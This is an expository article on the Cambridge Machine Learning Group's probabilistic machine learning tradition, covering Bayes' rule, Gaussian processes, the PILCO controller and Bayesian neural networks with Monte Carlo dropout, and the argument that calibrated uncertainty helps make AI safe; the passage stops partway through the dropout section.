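# Cambridge's Probabilistic Machine Learning Tradition and the Case for Uncertainty as a Route to Safe AI

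## The Cambridge group and its probabilistic view of learning

The Machine Learning Group in the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering specialises in probabilistic machine learning. In this approach, a learning system considers many possible explanations of its data, assigns a probability to each, and makes predictions only as confident as those probabilities warrant. People also call the approach Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. In the 2010s, several of the group's students applied it to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. These networks ordinarily give an answer without reliably indicating how much evidence supports it.

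From about 2016, some of these researchers also argued that a system that can tell when it does not know is safer, because it can slow down or hand the decision to a person instead of carrying on into situations it was not trained for. This depends on the uncertainty estimates being accurate, even in unfamiliar conditions, and on somebody acting on them. Much of the worry about advanced AI also concerns systems that pursue the wrong goal or deceive people, and it is not clear that ignorance is the problem in those cases. How widely the argument applies depends first on what these researchers mean by a probability.

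### Probability as a degree of belief

Most people first learn about probability as a frequency. A fair coin, for example, lands heads in about half of a long run of tosses. Bayesians also use probability for single cases, such as whether a particular patient has a rare disease. The patient either has the disease or does not, so the probability here is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly the available information supports a statement. Two people with different information can reasonably give different numbers.

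Zoubin Ghahramani, one of the two people who built the group, set out the approach in a review for the journal Nature. Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, derives the whole apparatus from two rules, which he illustrates with the weather. The sum rule gives the probability of rain in Cambridge as a total over cases: rain in Cambridge with rain in London, plus rain in Cambridge with cloud in London, plus rain in Cambridge with sun in London. The product rule gives the probability of rain in both cities as the probability of rain in Cambridge times the probability of rain in London given rain in Cambridge. Together they yield Bayes' rule:

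P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

Here D is the data and θ (theta) is whatever is unknown in the model, such as the slope of a line or the weights of a neural network.

- P(θ) is the prior: the probability of each value of θ before the data come in.
- P(D | θ) is the likelihood: how probable these data would be if that value of θ were the true one.
- P(θ | D) is the posterior: the probability of each value of θ once the data are in.
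- P(D) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood: the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one.

Every term is conditional on some model m correctly describing how the data arise. Ghahramani writes the m each time, but many people omit it, which makes the assumption easy to forget.

To predict something new, a Bayesian does not pick the best θ and throw the rest away. She takes the prediction that each θ would make and averages them all, weighted by the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

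P(next | D) = ∫ P(next | θ) P(θ | D) dθ

For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times in three tosses, and let θ be its probability of heads. The usual shortcut, maximum likelihood, picks the θ under which the data are most probable. The likelihood of three heads is θ³, which is largest at θ = 1, so the point estimate is 1.0. Taken literally, this means the coin can never land tails, but three tosses are too little evidence for that conclusion.

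The Bayesian answer starts from a uniform prior, which gives every value of θ between 0 and 1 the same density. The evidence is the integral of θ³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4, so the posterior is θ³ divided by 1/4, or 4θ³. The predictive probability of heads on the fourth toss is the integral of θ × 4θ³ from 0 to 1, which is 4/5. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the predictive probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 heads in 300 tosses, it is 301/302, or about 0.997.

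Maximum likelihood gives an estimate of 1.0 for both coins, though one estimate rests on a hundred times as much evidence as the other. The posterior reflects this difference. After three heads, there is still a 1 in 16 chance that the coin favours tails, and θ exceeds 0.47 with 95% probability. After 300 heads, θ exceeds 0.99 with the same probability.

The same arithmetic can combine several pieces of evidence. Ghahramani gives the example of a rare disease with a prior probability of about 1 in 90,000. A certain symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. If a patient has the symptom, the probability of disease rises to only 0.088%. A genetic marker for predisposition to the disease, considered on its own, raises it to 0.079%. A patient with both has a 6% chance of having the disease. Most people's intuitive estimates of all these figures would be badly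 wrong.

### Why beliefs should obey these rules

Ghahramani gives two arguments that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. One comes from the physicist Richard Cox, who began with a few requirements for any sensible system of belief. He required that a single number express how plausible a statement is, that the plausibility of "A and B" depend on the plausibility of A and on that of B given A, and that two valid routes to the same conclusion give the same number. Together with some technical conditions, these requirements imply that the numbers must follow the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale. Some people think real ignorance calls for a range of probabilities, and Cox's argument gives them no reason to change their minds, because it assumes a single number from the start.

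The other argument is about betting. Suppose somebody gives both rain and no rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6. She then considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both, she spends £1.20 but only one ticket pays, so she loses 20p whether or not it rains. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and according to the theorems that Ghahramani cites, anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept one.

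Declining to bet would not make her numbers consistent, because the bets only reveal a contradiction that is already there. A more serious gap is that this version of the argument covers only the beliefs a person holds at one moment. Showing that she should also move from prior to posterior by Bayes' rule takes a longer version, with bets both before and after the evidence arrives.

Even if both arguments are correct, they require only that an observer's beliefs be consistent with one another, and don't determine which beliefs the observer starts with. Three observers of the same coin, for example, can have different priors. Anna has the uniform prior. Ben began with that prior too, but he has since seen this coin land heads 50 times and tails 50 times, and his posterior from those tosses is now his prior. Carl is certain that the coin is fair. The table gives each observer's probability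 of heads on the next toss.

| Observer | Before any new toss | After 3 heads in 3 | After 300 heads in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (uniform prior) | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| Ben (50 heads and 50 tails already) | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Carl (certain the coin is fair) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three are coherent, so no bookmaker can get any of them to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. But Carl will always call the coin fair, because he gave a biased coin a prior probability of exactly zero, and no evidence can raise it.

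Unless a prior is as rigid as Carl's, data tend to outweigh it. Ghahramani cites the classical result that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior in a model with a fixed set of parameters concentrates around a single point near the maximum-likelihood estimate as the data grow. He gives two reasons why large data sets don't make the probabilistic approach unnecessary. First, some Bayesian models have in effect infinitely many parameters, so they can keep learning however much data they receive. Second, many large data sets are collections of small ones. A hospital, for example, may hold millions of records but have very little information about a new patient.

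More data do not repair a wrong model, however. If a machine strictly alternates heads and tails, anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next toss. Anna's method cannot, because it assumes that each toss is independent of the one before. After 300 tosses, it has counted 150 heads and 150 tails, and it gives heads a probability of exactly one half on the next toss. Its posterior for θ is narrow, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so by the method's own measure there is little left to learn about the coin. This matters for the safety argument because the posterior expresses uncertainty about θ within the model, but not about whether the model is any good.

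Bayesians can partly remedy this by applying Bayes' rule to the models themselves. Suppose "the coin is fair" and "the coin has some unknown bias" start with equal odds. Three heads have probability 1/8 under the fair-coin model and 1/4 under the other, so the unknown bias leads by 2 to 1. A head followed by a tail has probability 1/4 under the fair-coin model and 1/6 under the other, so the fair coin leads by 3 to 2. The more flexible model spreads its probability over more possible results, so it loses when a simpler one fits just as well. Ghahramani calls this the Bayesian Ockham's Razor. However, it only ranks the models that someone has proposed. For the alternating machine, it favors the fair coin by about 14 to 1, even though neither model describes the alternation.

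Checking the model from outside does help. Ghahramani points out that one can always generate imaginary data from a well-defined probabilistic model to see what it assumes. Simulated tosses from either coin model would contain runs of heads and runs of tails, while the machine's would contain none, but someone has to compare them to notice the difference. The tradition's more ambitious answer was to use models so flexible that they leave little out, above all Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Even then, as Ghahramani says in a footnote, "all predictions involve assumptions".

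A practical obstacle is that the averages in these formulas run over every unknown in the model, and nobody can compute them exactly for a model of any significant size. In Ghahramani's account, this sets Bayesians apart from much of machine learning, because their main computational problem is integration, whereas most of their colleagues optimise. In practice, Bayesians approximate these averages. Alessandro Ialongo, whose 2022 doctoral thesis appears among the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Publications*, wrote that the point of inference is to hold calibrated beliefs, and that biased approximations defeat it in noisy, nonlinear systems or where data are scarce, which is where a good uncertainty estimate matters most.

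Ghahramani argued for the probabilistic approach in problems where a decision may depend on the amount of uncertainty. He set aside speech and image recognition, where data were abundant and neural networks were then breaking records without overtly representing uncertainty about their parameters. He also admitted that people in the field still disagreed about how much it mattered to represent uncertainty in full.

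### How the group formed

At Cambridge, the probabilistic view of learning was present in physics before it was in engineering. David MacKay worked at the Cavendish Laboratory, the university's physics department. He published work in 1992 that put probability distributions over the weights of a neural network, and in 1997 he and Mark Gibbs worked on reducing the amount of computation that Gaussian processes require.

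The group in Engineering took shape in 2006 and 2007. According to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's early news log, Ghahramani started a new machine learning course there in autumn 2006, a reading group and a series of tutorial lectures were running by January 2007, Carl Edward Rasmussen joined as a lecturer that March, and the group's website went online in July.

Both men had worked in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. Rasmussen took his doctorate under Hinton and then worked at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, according to the Cambridge ELLIS Unit's *Carl Edward Rasmussen*. (ELLIS is a European network of AI laboratories.) Ghahramani was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton before joining the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which Hinton founded at University College London in 1998. Ghahramani's page, *Zoubin Ghahramani*, shows that he was still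 teaching a course at University College in the autumn of 2005. Before they met again in Cambridge, he and Rasmussen had written *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model* with Matthew Beal, which the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Carl Edward Rasmussen* dates to 2002. Richard Turner, who later became a professor in the group, also took his doctorate at the Gatsby Unit, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Richard E Turner*.

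A good part of this tradition came from outside Cambridge. Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla in 1989, and John Denker and Yann LeCun in 1991, worked on distributions over network weights before MacKay did. Radford Neal, another of Hinton's students in Toronto, worked out the link between very wide neural networks and Gaussian processes. Rasmussen wrote the standard textbook on Gaussian processes (2006) with Chris Williams, who was never a member of the group. Neil Lawrence led a probabilistic modelling group in Sheffield and set up summer schools on Gaussian processes before moving to Cambridge's computer science department in 2019.

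The Cambridge Machine Learning Group points visitors to Bayesian work elsewhere in Cambridge, at Microsoft Research (where Chris Bishop and Tom Minka worked), the Statistical Laboratory, the Computer Laboratory, and the signal processing group in Engineering. World Wide's *Machine Learning*, a listing of academic posts, describes a joint doctoral programme that the group ran from 2014 with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen.

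Still, Yarin Gal, one of the group's doctoral students, recalled in July 2015 that he had more than once heard people call it "the most Bayesian machine learning group in the world". He was an insider repeating a compliment, so this doesn't establish how the group compared with others. Gal had spent years working on Gaussian processes, and when he first tried deep learning, he found it odd to use models that gave an answer with no measure of uncertainty, because he could not tell a sensible prediction from a guess.

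### Teaching and students

The course Ghahramani started in 2006, 4F13, is now called Probabilistic Machine Learning. It is a fourth-year engineering module that students on the university's machine learning master's course also take, according to Rasmussen's page, *Carl Edward Rasmussen*. The group hosted the international Machine Learning Summer School for two weeks in 2009, and the Cambridge ELLIS Unit held summer schools on probabilistic machine learning in 2023 and 2024. Ghahramani lectured on Bayesian modelling at summer schools in La Palma in 2012 and Tübingen in 2013.

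The group spread most of its influence through its doctoral students and postdocs, and it now lists more than a hundred former members. Rasmussen's own list includes Andrew Gordon Wilson, David Duvenaud, Rowan McAllister and Mark van der Wilk. All four worked with Gaussian processes or closely related methods, but on rather different problems.

Wilson designed new covariance kernels, the part of a Gaussian process that determines how strongly the values at two inputs are related. His kernels were meant to find patterns in data automatically and extend them beyond the data. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Latest News* reported in January 2014 that his thesis had won a £10,000 prize.

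Duvenaud worked on building such models automatically from simple parts. This work led to the Automatic Statistician, a program that searches through combinations of smooth trends, cycles and noise, then writes a report of 5 to 15 pages on the model it finds. A sample report reproduced in Ghahramani's review describes nine components in a time series from the late 1950s to the 1990s. The software also automatically ran the kind of outside check that the alternating coin example needed, and the report includes a warning of statistically significant discrepancies between the data and one component of the model.

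McAllister worked on control, where a machine has to learn the effects of its actions from a handful of trials. Rasmussen had long been interested in this problem and used Bayesian methods to make a unicycle balance by itself. A controller with little data needs an estimate of how wrong its model of the machine might be, or it will plan as if the model's errors were correct. Van der Wilk worked on approximations that make Gaussian processes computationally feasible on large data sets.

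Turner's students went further into approximation, and his page, *Rich Turner*, lists their theses and dates. Yingzhen Li (2013 to 2018) wrote *Approximate Inference: New Visions*, on methods for estimating averages that nobody can compute exactly. Andrew Foong (2018 to 2022) devoted part of his thesis to the same problem in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Whether the theory that works for the coin also works in a large network depends on these methods, since a poor approximation can give the network an error bar that means very little.

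Gal did his doctorate with Ghahramani on a grant from Google, according to *Yarin Gal*, a profile by OATML, the Oxford research group he now leads. He found that dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units of a network, could also be used to estimate the network's uncertainty with very little extra work. He submitted his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016), that September. He announced it on his website in a post also titled *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, where he listed a discussion of AI safety and model uncertainty first among the thesis's new material.

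Alex Kendall belonged to the computer vision group in the same department, under Roberto Cipolla. In 2017 he and Gal wrote a paper on which kinds of uncertainty a vision system needs. His essay *Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI* starts from the premise that image data call for deep learning, and that deep learning is bad at modelling uncertainty.

Rasmussen heads the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, the larger laboratory that includes the group, according to his profile on the lab's site. Sources disagree on who leads the group itself. The University of Cambridge's undated *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS* names Ghahramani, while the Cambridge ELLIS Unit's biography, also undated, names Rasmussen. In a November 2025 recruitment notice, *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge*, Hernández Lobato (2025) put the group at about 40 researchers and named eight of them: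 Ghahramani, Rasmussen, Turner, himself, Adrian Weller, Hong Ge, Miri Zilka and Ayush Tewari. Applicants could choose any of the eight except Ghahramani as supervisor.

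## Gaussian processes and error bars that widen away from the data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given some measurements, it produces a best guess and an error bar for every input. The error bars widen as the inputs move away from the data, and the safety argument relies on this. How fast they widen depends on an assumption about the function, and that assumption can be wrong.

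### A probability distribution over functions

In the coin example, the unknown was a single number, but it can also be a whole curve, such as the temperature of a room over a day. A curve has a value at infinitely many points, so nobody can write down a probability for each possible curve. A Gaussian process avoids this problem by describing only finite sets of points. In *Regression*, a chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), Rasmussen and Williams define it as a "collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution". This means that the function's values at any handful of inputs together follow a bell curve in several dimensions.

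Two ingredients specify the process completely. The mean function gives the expected value at each input before any data arrive, and people usually set it to zero. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs x and x′, which measures how strongly they vary together. A very common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ_f² is the signal variance, which sets how far the function typically strays from its mean, and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly the distance along the input axis before the function can change much. Function values at inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length-scales.

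To see what learning means here, imagine drawing a huge number of random curves from this prior and discarding every curve that disagrees with the measurements. The surviving curves represent the posterior. Nobody has to do this in practice, because if the measurement noise is also Gaussian, the posterior mean and variance at a new input x* have exact formulas (for a prior mean of zero):

mean(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

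variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k*

- y is the column of n measured outputs.
- K is the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs.
- k* is the column of n kernel values between the new input and each measured input, and the ᵀ turns it into a row.
- σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the noise affects each measurement separately.
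- The exponent ⁻¹ means the inverse of the matrix.

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value, k(x*, x*), minus a second term for how much the data reduce uncertainty about the function at x*.

If the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the measured outputs y. A measurement far out of line with the others therefore narrows the error bars exactly as much as one that fits perfectly.

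For a single measurement, y = 1 at x = 0, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, K + σₙ² I is the number 1.01. With a length-scale of 1, the kernel value between x = 0 and x = 1 is exp(−1/2), or 0.607. The mean at x = 1 is 0.607/1.01 = 0.60, and the variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.01 = 0.636, so the standard deviation is 0.80. The table gives the mean, plus or minus one standard deviation, for two length-scales.

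| Input x | Length-scale 1 | Length-scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 ± 0.80 | 0.99 ± 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 ± 1.00 | 0.95 ± 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |

At x = 3, the model with the short length-scale has returned to its prior, so the measurement no longer informs its prediction. The model with the long length-scale uses the same measurement to predict a value near 1 with fairly high confidence. If the true value is 0, that prediction is off by three standard deviations, and the model assigned a probability of about 0.2% to an error that large.

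A Gaussian process measures distance from the data in length-scales, so a length-scale that is too long makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Very far from the data, the error bar is 1 whatever the length-scale, because the assumed signal variance is 1. If the function actually varies by 100, that error bar is much too small.

### Choosing the length-scale

People rarely know the right length-scale in advance, so they usually estimate it from the data. The standard method is to pick the value with the highest marginal likelihood, the same quantity that compared the two coin models. For a Gaussian process, its logarithm is:

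log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σₙ² I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards a good fit to the data. The second penalises flexibility, because it contains a determinant, written with vertical bars, that is larger when the kernel lets the function's values vary more independently. The last term depends only on the number of measurements. Rasmussen's lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022) show that a short enough length-scale can fit the data almost exactly, but that the marginal likelihood doesn't favour it.

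Rasmussen and Williams tested this on artificial data from a process with a length-scale of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then fixed the length-scale at wrong values and chose the other parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, and the curve bent sharply to fit two neighbouring points that differed mostly because of noise. With a length-scale of 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89 because the model treated real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings. The test was favourable, though, because the data came from exactly the kind of process the model assumed.

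Choosing the length-scale from the data works much less well when there is very little data. With one measurement, as in the table, the length-scale drops out of the formula, so 1 and 10 score the same. If a second measurement at x = 3 comes out at −1, the data favour the short length-scale by about 13 million to 1. If it comes out at 0.9, they favour the long one by only about 4.5 to 1. A measurement in the right place can easily refute a long length-scale, but a few measurements that agree with one another are only weak evidence for it.

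Picking only the best-scoring length-scale ignores that doubt. After the measurement of 0.9, somebody who started with equal odds should still give the short length-scale a probability of 18%, but the usual procedure treats the long one as certain. This is the same shortcut as maximum likelihood for the coin, applied one level up, to the length-scale. Averaging over length-scales would avoid it but require more computation. The marginal likelihood can also have several peaks, as Williams points out in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, so a program that climbs to the nearest one may settle on a poor explanation of the data.

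### PILCO, a controller that plans with error bars

The group's best-known demonstration that these error bars are useful came from robotics. Machines wear out, so a robot can't learn a task by failing thousands of times. One remedy is to learn a model of how the machine moves and practise on the model instead, provided that the controller allows for the model's errors. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used a Gaussian process to do this. The name stands for "probabilistic inference for learning control", and the method has five steps:

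1. Apply random controls to the machine and record what happens.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the recordings. Its input is the machine's current state and the control applied, and its output is the change in state by the next time step.
3. Predict a whole trial under the current controller. The program starts with a distribution over initial states, passes it through the Gaussian process to get a distribution over next states, then passes that through in turn, and so on. The exact result is not a bell curve, so the program replaces it at each step with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.
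4. Add up the expected cost over the trial, calculate how it would change with each of the controller's parameters, and adjust them to reduce it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
5. Run the new controller on the real machine once, add the recordings to the data, and return to step 2.

The main test was a cart on a track with a pendulum hanging from it. The controller could only push the cart sideways, and had to swing the pendulum up and balance it upside down. On the real apparatus, PILCO learned this from 17.5 seconds of experience in a handful of trials, with no human demonstrations or equations of motion. Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared it with earlier methods that also learned the task from scratch, all of which needed at least ten times as much interaction.

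Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, reported a second hardware test on a robot arm that cost about $370. The arm was so loose that a tap on its base made its tip swing in a radius of about 2 cm, and it had no joint position sensors, so a depth camera tracked the block in its gripper. PILCO learned to stack foam blocks with a separate controller for each of five blocks. Each controller needed about 50 seconds of experience, and the five needed 230 seconds in total because they shared the first random trial. In simulation, PILCO also learned to balance a unicycle from about 30 seconds of experience and succeeded in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

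To find out how much the error bars contributed, the same researchers repeated the simulated cart-pole task using the Gaussian process's mean prediction without its variance. Learning succeeded in 94.52% of cases with the variance and 0% without it. Random pushes almost never bring the pendulum near the upright position, so at first the model has to extrapolate there, and without error bars the planner treats an essentially arbitrary extrapolation as certain. The result is strong evidence that PILCO needs its error bars, though some of the slower methods solved the same task without them by using far more data.

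Deisenroth and Rasmussen chose PILCO's target state and the form of its controller. They also wrote the cost function, which is 0 at the target and rises towards 1 with distance from it. PILCO models uncertainty about how the machine moves, but not about whether an upright pendulum is the right goal.

The cost function also determines how uncertainty affects the controller's choices. Suppose the target is at 0 and the cost of being at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²/2). If the predicted position is 0, the expected cost is 0.005 with an error bar of 0.1 and 0.55 with an error bar of 2, so minimizing it favors certainty. If the predicted position is 3, the expected cost is 0.99 with the narrow error bar and 0.82 with the wide one. Minimizing it now favors uncertainty, because a wide distribution has some chance of including the target. Deisenroth and colleagues regard this as a useful form of automatic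 exploration. It is useful for a pendulum, but on a machine that could hurt somebody, it would mean heading for the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain.

The error bars could also make the program cautious. In another experiment, the researchers put obstacles around the robot arm and added a penalty for collisions to the cost function. The early controllers, which had the most uncertain models, kept well clear of the obstacles, and the arm never hit one, even during training. This caution also depended on a person specifying that collisions were bad.

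### Computation, high dimensions and overconfident plans

The exact formulas require solving equations that involve K + σₙ² I. The computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. PILCO switched to an approximation after 300 data points. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples for another robot arm, for which the exact method would take over three million times as much work as for 300. They used an approximation built around 4,096 of the examples. It still predicted the arm's torques well, with a squared error of 1.1% of the variance, compared with 7.5% for a linear model.

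Many approximations replace the full data set with a smaller set of invented points that summarise it. The Cambridge group's list of papers, *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*, includes much work on the weaknesses of these approximations. Thang Bui and Turner observed in 2014 that maintaining accuracy requires more invented points as the range of the inputs grows, which is a problem for long time series. An approximation can also make the error bars less reliable. In 2022, Wessel Bruinsma, Martin Tegnér and Turner redesigned a Gaussian process model for signals, partly because a simplifying assumption in the original had left its uncertainties poorly calibrated.

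Gaussian processes also have trouble with inputs that have many dimensions. If two inputs differ by half a length-scale in every dimension, the squared-exponential kernel gives their values a correlation of 0.88 with one dimension, 0.08 with 20, and about 4 in a million with 100. With many dimensions, almost every new input therefore looks far from the data, and the error bar is as wide as the prior nearly everywhere. That width may be justified, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. Giving each dimension its own length-scale helps if only a few of them matter. For images, differences between individual pixels are a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. The block-stacking arm avoided this problem because separate tracking software reduced its camera's 640 × 480 image to the three coordinates of the block's position, and the Gaussian process used those instead of the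 image.

PILCO also forecasts as if the learned model's errors at successive steps were independent, so that they partly cancel out, when in fact a wrong model tends to be wrong in the same direction at every step. Suppose the model misjudges a cart's movement by an unknown but constant amount, with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. After 25 steps, the length of a planned trial in the simulated cart-pole task, the total error has a standard deviation of 25 cm. If the errors were independent, it would be only 5 cm.

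Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledged that this can make PILCO underestimate its uncertainty, but replied that the Gaussian approximation in step 3 is usually conservative and that the forecasts were usually not overconfident in simulation. That is reassuring for pendulum tasks, but it relies on one error offsetting another. Forecasts that are too narrow can reduce performance. When Deisenroth and colleagues tried a faster approximation that tends to understate the variance, success on the simulated cart-pole task fell from about 95% to about 83%.

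In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen replaced the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, citing the neglected correlation and the computation that Gaussian processes require. The two models are closely related, since a very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Gaussian processes remain most useful where each measurement is slow or expensive and there are few inputs. *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, a tutorial by the MIT researcher Broderick (2026), presents Bayesian optimisation as an application. This method searches for the best settings for something that takes a long time to test, such as a chemical recipe. The program fits a Gaussian process to the tests so far, then proposes the next test where the predicted result is good or where the error bar is wide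 because little is known there.

Gaussian processes have also long been used in mapping, to estimate values across a whole region from measurements at a few known locations. Geostatisticians call this method kriging, according to the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*. The chapter also treats Gaussian processes as surrogates, which are quick statistical substitutes for something that takes a lot of time or resources to run. An engineer can run a slow computer simulation at a few dozen settings, fit a Gaussian process to the results and use its error bars to decide which setting to simulate next.

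## Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout

Neural networks handle images well, where Gaussian processes struggle, but ordinary neural networks lack error bars. Bayesian neural networks are meant to supply them by placing probability distributions over the weights. For a large network, the methods people use, including Monte Carlo dropout, only approximate the posterior. The safety argument depends most on error bars that widen where there are no data, and some of these methods lose that property.

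### From one set of weights to a distribution

A simple neural network has a layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the units' values. A deep network stacks several such hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the data, usually with a penalty on large weights called weight decay.

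Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. A classifier still gives probabilities, because a final step called the softmax turns its scores into numbers that add up to one, but these are calculated as if the weights were certain. Suppose the training data lie between x = −1 and x = 1, and a network scores class A against class B as 3x. The softmax gives class A a probability of 95% at x = 1 and almost exactly 100% at x = 10, far outside the data. If the data only fix the slope at 3 ± 2, there is a 7% chance that the slope is negative and that B is the better answer at x = 10. Averaging over the possible slopes keeps the probability of A below 93.4% however large x becomes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, use a sketch of the same effect to argue that people often mistake softmax outputs for the model's confidence.

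David MacKay studied how to do this averaging for neural networks in 1992, while at the California Institute of Technology. He used an approximation that John Denker and Yann LeCun had proposed for networks the year before. It starts by training the network in the usual way to find the most probable weights, w*. It then fits a Gaussian around them:

P(w | D) ≈ Gaussian with mean w* and covariance A⁻¹

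Here A is the matrix of second derivatives of −log P(w | D) at w*, which measures how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak. A sharp peak means the data constrain the weights tightly, so the Gaussian is narrow.

After the coin lands 7 heads and 3 tails, with a uniform prior, the method gives a probability of heads of 0.70 ± 0.14, close to the exact posterior's mean of 0.67 and standard deviation of 0.13. After three heads in three tosses, the method fails because the posterior is highest at the edge, θ = 1, and has no rounded peak to fit.

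MacKay also used the approximation to estimate the marginal likelihood of networks of different sizes. According to Gal, MacKay found that a higher marginal likelihood correlated with lower error on new data, so it could help choose a network's size. He also found that the correlation sometimes failed because the prior was unsuitable, for example when it forced the weights of different layers to share one scale.

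The matrix A is a serious obstacle for larger networks because it has one row and one column per weight. For a network with a million weights, which is small by today's standards, A has a trillion entries. Keeping only the diagonal would save memory but discard all the correlations between weights.

Radford Neal objected to the single Gaussian because a network's posterior can have many separate peaks. In his 1995 thesis, he instead drew samples from the posterior without assuming any shape for it. His method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. The program gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion, and accepts or rejects its final position using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. After many pushes, the accepted positions form a sample from the posterior. Neal repeated some of MacKay's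 experiments with this method. According to Gal, he confirmed some results but could not reproduce others, presumably because of errors in the Gaussian approximation.

Neal's thesis also explains why very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes. If every weight has an independent Gaussian prior, the output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of many independent random contributions, one from each hidden unit. If each contribution shrinks suitably as units are added, the outputs at any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The nonlinear function and the prior determine the kernel.

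Sampling works well for small networks, but each proposed sample takes many simulated steps, and each step needs a pass through the whole data set. The posterior is also very complicated. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so a layer of 50 units produces about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent copies of every peak in the posterior.

This affects the case for being Bayesian at all. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, points out that Cox's argument and the Dutch book arguments support exact inference but give no way to rank methods of approximate inference, which is "the only kind anybody does". These arguments therefore can't justify an approximate method, so people have to test what it does.

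### Dropout as approximate inference

Variational inference replaces the integral over weights with an optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w) / P(w | D)] dw

This is zero only if the two distributions match. It contains the unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising a quantity that people can estimate, the evidence lower bound:

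E_q[log P(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The E_q term is the average fit to the data over weights drawn from q, and the other term keeps q close to the prior.

In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used what is now called the mean-field family, in which every weight has its own independent Gaussian. It doubles the number of values to train, since each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation. It can also make the posterior look too narrow. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.95, the closest independent Gaussians have standard deviations only 31% as large as the true ones.

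Gal and Ghahramani found a family of distributions that many engineers were already using without knowing it. Each time a training example passes through the network, dropout randomly switches off units, each with some fixed probability, which helps stop the network from fitting noise. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so each random pattern of units corresponds to one setting of the weights. Together, the patterns define a distribution q, in which each unit's outgoing weights are either all at their trained values or all zero.

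Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the divergence between this q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. The usual practice is to turn dropout off once training ends. They left it on:

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay as usual.
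2. For a new input, run the network T times, switching off a fresh random set of units each time. Call the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T.
3. Take their average as the prediction.
4. Take their variance, plus the variance of the noise in the data, as the uncertainty.

In symbols, for a single output:

mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean²

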